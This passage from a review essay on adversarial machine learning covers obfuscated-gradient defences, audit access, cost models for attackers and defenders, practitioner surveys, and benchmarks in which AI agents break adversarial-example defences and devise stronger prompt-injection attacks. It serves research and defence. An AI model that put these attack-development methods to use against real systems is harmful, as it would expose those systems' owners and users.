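Other defences altered the input at random, which changed the gradient's direction each time, so the team averaged the gradient over many random draws. A third group of defences used such long calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. For these, the team rewrote the problem in terms of other variables whose gradients did neither.

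The first technique also limits the protection that secret or awkward preprocessing can give. Attackers can often ignore a step that leaves a picture looking much the same, but not the step that turns network packets into traffic statistics, because the statistics look nothing like the packets.

Four of the seven defences fell to 0% accuracy and two more to 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55%, although the team argued that the idea behind it offered no protection and that flaws in the implementation had hampered their attack. These figures are for each defence alone, though three of the papers had proposed adding adversarial training. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47%, and the other kept 15% against changes half as large.

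Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence may be obfuscating its gradients. One is that a query attack does better than a white-box one, and another is that random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed. The gradient attack may also fail to improve when larger changes are allowed, or fall short of 100% success even with no limit on the changes. None of this could happen if the gradient attack were finding the worst case, so any of these signs means that R* is lower than the measured figure.

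Most of the tests in this episode lacked an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. The episode is often cited as a reason to test with gradients, but the designers of these defences had already assumed a white-box attacker, and attacks that follow the gradient over many steps had become standard. Carlini and colleagues say that running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough. Having the parameters helps a tester see why an attack is failing and fix it, but does not ensure that testers will try to do so.

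Obfuscation is also a problem when attackers have no gradients, because the model still makes errors that they may find with queries or a surrogate. A company that trusted one of these defences because a gradient attack had failed could be exposed to attackers without gradients, the kind it was most likely to meet. Nine papers on image classifiers from one year are a small sample, but the defences for language models in the previous section failed in much the same way, mostly against attacks that didn't use gradients.

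### A double standard for attacks and defences

Eykholt and colleagues accept that many defences were weak, but argue that reviewers overreacted. They say reviewers now expect a defence to be almost perfect, and may reject one because they suspect some unspecified attack would break it. Attack papers get easier treatment. For example, the paper on covering up access to hospital records appeared at a leading security conference even though it assumed the attacker had the monitoring model.

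Eykholt and colleagues give two examples from ICLR 2020. In one, a reviewer dismissed a defence as "merely a clever version of gradient masking" that only made attacks harder to design. In the other, a reviewer asked for adaptive attacks. The authors replied that they had already run some and asked how to improve them, but received no answer. Eykholt and colleagues also counted the papers on evasion at two major security conferences in 2023, and found 21 on attacks and 4 on defences.

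Two reviews are only anecdotal evidence, and Eykholt and colleagues take no position on whether those defences worked. We would need to know how many papers of each kind researchers submitted to tell whether the count shows bias. Zhang's count, described earlier, found slightly more defence papers than attack papers at general machine-learning conferences.

Logic also explains some of the imbalance. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack can show that a defence fails, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. But this justifies the imbalance only in how reviewers judge whether an attack works. Many attack papers also say or imply that somebody could carry out the attack in practice, and reviewers could ask for evidence of that as firmly as they ask for adaptive tests.

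The standard has affected what researchers build. Eykholt and colleagues found that all 31 defences against evasion in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library, either filter the input or change the model. A defence that limits queries or bans accounts shows no benefit in a test where the attacker has a private copy of the model and can try as often as they like.

Carlini and colleagues' guidelines are less strict than this about access. They say that a defence's designers should state its threat model, and that anyone who claims to have broken the defence must stay within that threat model. They also say that a paper about protecting a spam detector from attackers without direct access to the model needs a very different evaluation from one about the worst-case reliability of a self-driving car. Under these guidelines, a reviewer is right to insist that the attacker know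 how the defence works, but rejecting a defence just because its attacker lacks the parameters goes further than they require.

Rejecting imperfect defences may also slow their improvement. Eykholt and colleagues cite AI-Guardian, a defence that appeared at a major conference in 2023 despite having flaws. Its developers then improved it by working with the people who had found the flaws.

### Leaks, releases and auditors

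A model's parameters may not stay secret for as long as the model is in use. Outsiders may obtain them, as the Clearview AI and NeuralHash cases showed, and companies sometimes publish models they had kept private. Testing with gradients shows in advance how much protection would remain. Ordinary security measures can make leaks less likely, and a company can replace a leaked model, so the test's importance depends on how likely a leak is and how quickly the owner could respond. The case for testing is clearest when the owner intends to release the model, because outsiders will have the gradients from the first day.

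Unlike attackers, auditors can get gradient access with the owner's consent. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outside evaluators of AI systems need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. At the time, publicly known outside audits of leading private models had relied mainly on that kind of access.

They argue first that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. An auditor limited to queries has to guess which inputs might cause trouble and can easily miss rare failures. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying problem. An auditor with access to the parameters can search for failures systematically, examine the model separately from the filters around it, and fine-tune it to check for dormant harmful abilities.

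Giving auditors a model's parameters could cause a leak. Casper and colleagues instead suggest "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This still allows gradient attacks and fine-tuning. A developer could provide it through a software interface or in a secure room, backed by legal agreements.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box audits as a minimum, not as a substitute for deeper access. Such audits carry fewer risks, work for any type of model, and show how the system would really behave. Observing the whole system is important when a product has several layers of defence, because a gradient computed on the model alone could be misleading. But a black-box audit shows the system's behaviour only on the inputs the auditor tried. The paper leaves open when an audit needs stronger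 access.

For language models, the gradient may not be the most useful thing an auditor gets. In the previous section's experiments, gradient attacks on text often did no better than other kinds of search. Fine-tuning and attacks that directly alter the model's internal activations avoid this weakness because they don't have to find a sequence of words. Both require the access that Casper and colleagues recommend, so their conclusion could hold even if gradient attacks on text never improve.

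### A research problem or a security threat

Part of the disagreement arises because papers give a security reason for work that has a different purpose. Catherine Olsson's essay *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) proposes keeping research problems separate from real-world threats, a distinction that experts usually understand but journalists and policymakers often miss. Olsson thinks adversarial examples deserve serious concern, but finds most explanations of why "overly literal". Adversarial examples prove that a certain kind of failure exists. A system that is safe only if its classifier never makes an obvious mistake is unsafe, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

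Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for studying adversarial examples that don't involve criminals. One is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search may find it quickly. If a determined search finds no failure, one is unlikely to happen by accident. The other reason is to compare machines with people. A model can be more accurate than humans on ordinary images and still fail on altered ones that would fool nobody, which suggests that it recognises things differently.

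For both purposes the tester should use the strongest search available, whatever access criminals have. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini gives the example of a cat picture that a model labels as guacamole. Nobody will attack a real system that way, but the error points to something fundamental about how such models behave. In his 2021 slides, Carlini applies the same view to defences, valuing them more for what researchers learn from them than for whether they are robust.

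The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* is more sceptical. It suggests that small changes may have become popular because they are easy to study. The problem fits in one short equation and requires no knowledge of spam, malware or any other field. The post also quotes Gilmer and colleagues' observation that the best solutions to this problem did not seem to work under other threat models. Li and colleagues later found the same with malware.

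That is a good reason not to present progress on the research problem as progress in security, but it doesn't justify abandoning the research. If researchers kept the two separate, a paper that used gradients to alter a picture of a stop sign would not need to describe vandals altering real signs, and it could not present its success rate as an estimate of the danger to drivers.

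## Cost, risk and what defenders should do

Criminals who attack models for money compare the expected gain with the cost of the attack, and companies face a similar calculation when choosing a defence. An attack that is possible may therefore not be worth carrying out, and the importance of gradient attacks depends partly on what the alternatives cost.

### When an attack pays

In simplified form, an attacker's expected profit from a method is

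profit = s · G − C,

where *s* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain from succeeding, and *C* is the cost, including time, tools and the risk of getting caught. A rational attacker chooses the most profitable method, and doesn't attack at all if every method would lose money.

Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include this reasoning for both sides. The system's designer first estimates the attacker's gain and cost, which indicate how likely the attack is. Likelihood and damage together give the risk, which the designer compares with the price of a countermeasure. The countermeasure is worth buying if

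expected loss without it − expected loss with it > its cost.

An invented example shows how the attacker's choice can change. Suppose a phisher expects to make $10,000 from a campaign that gets past a detector, and will use only one of two methods. Altering logos and wording by hand costs $200 in labour and works 40% of the time. A gradient attack works 70% of the time but costs $6,500: $3,000 to get a copy of the model or a good surrogate, and $3,500 to write and test the code.

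| Situation (invented figures) | Profit from manual tricks | Profit from gradient attack | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3,800 | $500 | Manual |
| The detector learns the manual tricks, which now work 5% of the time | $300 | $500 | Gradient |
| The manual tricks still work, but the gradient attack now costs $1,000 | $3,800 | $6,000 | Gradient |

At first the phisher prefers the manual tricks even though they fail more often. If nobody blocks those tricks, the gradient attack becomes the better choice only once it costs less than $3,200. Reuse could lower the cost that far without new technology, because a phisher who used the same copy and code for ten campaigns would pay $650 per campaign.

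The company's calculation has to allow for this switching. Suppose it faces 20 such campaigns a year and loses $15,000 each time one succeeds. Manual tricks work 40% of the time, so it loses $120,000 a year. Blocking them costs $60,000 a year and would cut the loss to $15,000 if no phishers switched. But suppose the lower profits drive away 12 of the phishers and the other eight switch to gradient attacks, which succeed 70% of the time. The company then loses $84,000 a year, so it has spent $60,000 to save $36,000.

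The people who pay for a defence may also not be the ones who suffer when it fails. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of ransomware that gets past a commercial detector. The customer pays the ransom or loses its data, while the vendor may lose nothing if it has insurance or its contract excludes liability. The vendor may even earn money by helping with the recovery. It can therefore reasonably reject a countermeasure that would save its customers far more than the countermeasure costs.

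### Optimisation or engineering

In July 2022 Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, explained on Twitter why adversarial examples were not among the team's first priorities. Saxe contrasted the simple malware detector that researchers imagine with the complicated pipeline of a real one. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce the discussion that followed between Konstantin Berlin, the head of the team, and Battista Biggio, a well-known researcher in the field.

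Biggio largely agreed with Saxe, but thought that an automated search could still find blind spots in complex systems if it made realistic changes to a program file. Berlin asked why Sophos should prioritise this when detectors already missed many attacks that were more common. Biggio replied that defences exist to make attacks harder, and that people should know when a model has not learned what they expect.

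Berlin then argued that the optimisation "is not the expensive part" and that attackers would spend more on building a tool that could produce many different attacks with no recognisable pattern in common. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale, and the attacker would then have to rewrite the tool. Biggio answered that this depended on the attack, since some of the changes, such as adding a section to a program, are legitimate. Biggio also said that the purpose of the research had always been to show that some designs, such as deep learning on a file's raw bytes, were much less secure than others, not to beat a real antivirus pipeline.

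Apruzzese and colleagues think both sides had a point but were discussing different attackers. Berlin's argument works for mass attacks. If a tool costs $50,000 to build and Sophos recognises its output after ten successes, each success costs $5,000, which few criminals running mass attacks could afford. An attacker targeting one company needs only one file to work, and may not care if Sophos blocks the tool that afternoon. Berlin's "few hours" was also a guess by someone whose employer sells the defence, and neither side offered a measurement.

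### What practitioners' systems allow

An attacker's costs depend heavily on the access they start with. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners, mainly to compare the access that six much-studied attacks need with the access that real projects allow. The earlier figures on public models come from the same survey. The team recruited participants through social media, LinkedIn and Slack groups. About three-quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and 201 answered every question.

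| Attack | What outsiders need | Projects that allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning (corrupting the training data) | The training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor (training a model to obey a secret trigger) | The training data, and a way to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | The model, and a way to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | A way to submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | A way to submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
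| Membership inference (finding out whose data a model learned from) | A way to submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference (finding out general facts about the training data) | The parameters | 4.8% |

Every attack was possible against some projects, but Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. In 20 of 32 papers on backdoors, the attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might be able to change it.

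Query limits showed a similar mismatch. Of 11 black-box evasion attacks, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. More than a third allowed no queries, about 15% allowed fewer than 100, and about 15% set no limit.

This mismatch matters less than it seems to, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works wherever the limit is higher, and about 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000. Further research that cut an attack from 900 queries to 200 would probably expose few additional systems, but getting well below 100 could expose many more.

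Researchers also miss some kinds of exposure. Among respondents who said that outsiders could not reach their training data, 17.4% took more than half of it from public sources, so an attacker could tamper with that data before the company collected it. Of all respondents, 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs but not see any output. An attacker with only that access would have to rely on transfer. Grosse and colleagues want more studies of transfer when the attacker doesn't know the target's data.

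More than half of the respondents worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 features, far fewer than a photograph has. Exact gradients help an attacker less against such models. In the linear example from the start, knowing every weight made the shift in the score about 10 times larger with 100 features and nearly 400 times larger with a colour image. An attacker who can see scores could also measure all 100 weights with 101 queries.

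The survey's margin of error of about 6% is probably too small, because it assumes a random sample and the respondents volunteered. Respondents' knowledge of AI security had no significant relationship with how much access their projects allowed, which suggests that many closed systems are closed for reasons other than security. A company could open one of these systems for commercial reasons without considering who might attack it.

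### What practitioners worry about

Surveys since 2020 have repeatedly found that people who build these systems give such attacks little thought. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise the early ones. Kumar and colleagues questioned 28 companies in 2020 and found that most did not know how to respond to attacks on their models and worried mainly about poisoning. Boenisch and colleagues titled their 2021 paper with a typical reply, "I never thought about securing my machine learning systems". In 2022 Bieringer and colleagues found that most developers they interviewed did not know enough about the subject to protect a production system, although a third felt insecure about it. Another team got the general response "Why do so?" when it asked practitioners about countermeasures that year.

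Industry analysts were more alarmed than practitioners. In 2020 the research company Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. The incident databases contain only a handful of cases and no evidence that this happened, so the practitioners' lack of concern was arguably closer to the truth.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Five had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, though their examples included privacy problems and weaknesses in embedded devices. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five thought poisoning best described the likely attack, and only two chose altered inputs. The study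 also gave 15 students two practical exercises in manipulating a model's training data. Afterwards more of the students saw a connection between machine learning and security, but this is evidence about teaching rather than about the threat.

Kakkad and colleagues report that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. If this is right, concern partly reflects what people have learned and is a poor guide to how exposed their systems are. But the evidence is weak, because the team ran six tests on 12 people, and the two results for security (p = 0.017 and p = 0.035) would not be significant after a standard correction for running several tests.

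There are better reasons not to treat low concern as evidence of low risk. Practitioners may not notice when an attack succeeds. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate from 1 to 100 how easily they would detect one, but the answers spread so evenly around 50 that the team could not use them. Vendors may not bear the losses, as in the ransomware example. But a practitioner can understand the attacks and still rank them low, as Berlin did, because other attacks do more damage. The survey results rarely show whether a low ranking reflects this judgement or ignorance.

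### Managing the risk without a robust model

Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should not try to build robust models, meaning ones that attackers cannot reliably fool. Robust models cost more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. They are worth building only if the attacks they stop would cost more than those extra mistakes.

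Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, whereas the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. The expected cost per prediction is then

ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

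robust model: [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp] · (1 − A + z).

Setting the two equal gives the largest loss of accuracy that a company should accept:

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

In their example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and both kinds of error do equal harm. The robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. The table extends this to other cases.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Largest acceptable loss if both errors cost the same | Largest acceptable loss if an attack costs 100 times as much |
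|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 percentage points | 47.7 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095 points | 0.94 points |

Accuracy losses can be large in practice. In the malware study described earlier, the strongest gradient training lowered the detector's accuracy on unaltered malware by about 13 percentage points. For a company that is rarely attacked, the model therefore supports Raff and colleagues' advice. But they accept that a successful fraud may cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary mistake, and the right-hand column shows how much this changes the result.

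Their argument about training costs is weaker. They say that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, but the multiple depends on the method. Running ten steps of projected gradient descent on each example before learning from it raises the computation about elevenfold, or more if the robust model also has to be larger. The extra cost also has to be divided by the number of predictions. An extra $1 million adds $1 to each prediction if the company makes a million of them, but a tenth of a cent if it makes a billion.

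The most important number is *p*, whose values Raff and colleagues chose by judgement. They rate all white-box attacks as impractical, with *p* close to zero, and evasion with less access as realistic. But their white-box attacker has the training data as well as the model, so their *p* may be too low for a model that anyone can extract from a phone.

To support their case, they sort eight supposedly real-world attacks by what limits the danger. The 2023 version of the paper describes all eight.

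| Case | What limits the danger, in their view | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Outsiders reported it, with no confirmed criminal use | A robust model |
| Clearview AI leak | Outsiders reported it, with no confirmed criminal use | Safer data storage and a robust model |
| Proofpoint spam filter | The same, and other parts of the filter still worked | Nothing in particular |
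| Shanghai tax fraud | Ordinary security could largely have prevented it | Fingerprints, or registration in person |
| Copying a translation service | Academic test; building a new service would make more sense | Nothing in particular |
| Hat with a printed pattern that defeats face recognition | Academic test; the pattern draws attention to the wearer | Cropping, or a human check |
| Sound that fools voice identification | Academic test in a controlled room | Accepting only registered devices |
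| Bing copying Google's search results | None listed | Nothing |

The sorting works best for the academic tests, where it is hard to see why a criminal would choose the attack. It is less convincing for the cases that outsiders reported. An honest report and a repair make that flaw less dangerous, but the attack still worked on a commercial product. The claim that the rest of Proofpoint's filter still worked comes from the company itself. The tax office could have required people to register in person, but it would have lost much of the convenience of checking faces remotely.

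Raff and colleagues recommend a robust model in two cases, Cylance and Clearview AI. In both, outsiders could access the company's files or product. Their advice therefore fits the earlier evidence on access better than the paper's title suggests.

They suggest that other companies use cheaper measures against evasion. A service can require a credit card or a registered key before it answers, add hand-written rules, or retrain its model every few months so that old attacks stop working. It can also look for customers whose behaviour makes little sense, such as someone in France who translates between many pairs of languages but never uses French.

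They also recommend carefully checking a random sample of predictions to measure *p* instead of guessing it. If staff check 3,000 predictions and find no attacks, the true share of attacks is probably below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. With equal costs and a 95% accurate model, a robust replacement would then be worthwhile only if it lost less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. But this check works only if staff can recognise an attack.

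Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks, and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also expect that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option as companies fix their other weaknesses, so they advise including robustness in long-term plans. In the invented example, the detector learns the manual tricks at this point.

### AI agents and the price of expertise

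The balance could also shift if gradient attacks become cheaper. AI agents can now write attack code, which used to require a specialist. If Berlin was right that engineering is the expensive part, agents reduce the cost that has probably discouraged attackers most.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could break published defences against adversarial examples. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code, but could run the code from only 46 papers. This gave them 51 implementations, and they added 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. The agent received the paper and the code, and had to produce images that fooled the defended model.

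One agent broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real research code, where the best agent broke 21%. In the version published later that year, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) raised the figures to 87% and 37% by combining several agents. The gap between the exercises and the research code suggests that the agents often knew how to attack a defence but struggled with disorganised, poorly documented software. Giving an agent a paper showing how to break the defence did not help much.

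Those scores are out of date. The project's web page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists models from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 3.7, and agents have become much better at programming since then. The benchmark is also only a rough measure of skill at gradient attacks, because published attacks had already broken some of the defences and searches that need no gradient may break others.

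Newer agents can develop attacks as well as apply known ones. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of more than 30 existing attacks on language models and let them write, test and revise new ones. The agents' methods outperformed all the earlier ones. The best was developed on unrelated models, yet it succeeded in every test against a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the strongest earlier method. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning existing ideas, and the agents did much worse without the library. Even so, attackers now need much less expertise, because agents can do the combining and tuning for them.

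In *Claudini*, the method carried over between models, but an attacker still has to compute a new target's gradients to use it there. Agents therefore help attackers who lack expertise much more directly than those who lack gradient access.

In the invented example, if an agent cuts the phisher's coding cost from $3,500 to $350 but a copy of the model still costs $3,000, the gradient attack makes a profit of $3,650, slightly less than the manual tricks. If the model is free to download but the phisher has to pay the full coding cost, the profit is $3,500, which is also less than the manual tricks make. With both savings, the profit is $6,650, far more than the manual tricks make. By this reasoning, the danger from agents should rise first for products built on open-weight models and for models on customers' devices.

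Agents make other attacks cheaper too. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) describes agents that break into company networks for less than a professional tester would charge. Cheaper break-ins could favour attackers who ignore the model, but they also make stealing its parameters cheaper. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a two-agent system for testing language models that achieved 20% higher success at 46% lower cost. However, the manual tricks in the example cost only $200 to begin with, so agents can't make them much more profitable, whereas they could save an attacker more on an expensive method that works well.

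None of these studies shows criminals using agents to write gradient attacks, and laboratory success rates don't account for the effort of getting past the rest of a production system. But a company that decided in 2023 that gradient attacks were too expensive for attackers to be a concern should redo the calculation with current prices, especially if outsiders can get its model.

Agents also make testing cheaper for the defender. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should now have to withstand attacks that agents have designed against it. A company already has its own model's parameters, while an outsider may still have to obtain them. If the model stays on the company's servers, the company can run the strongest gradient attacks before anyone else can.
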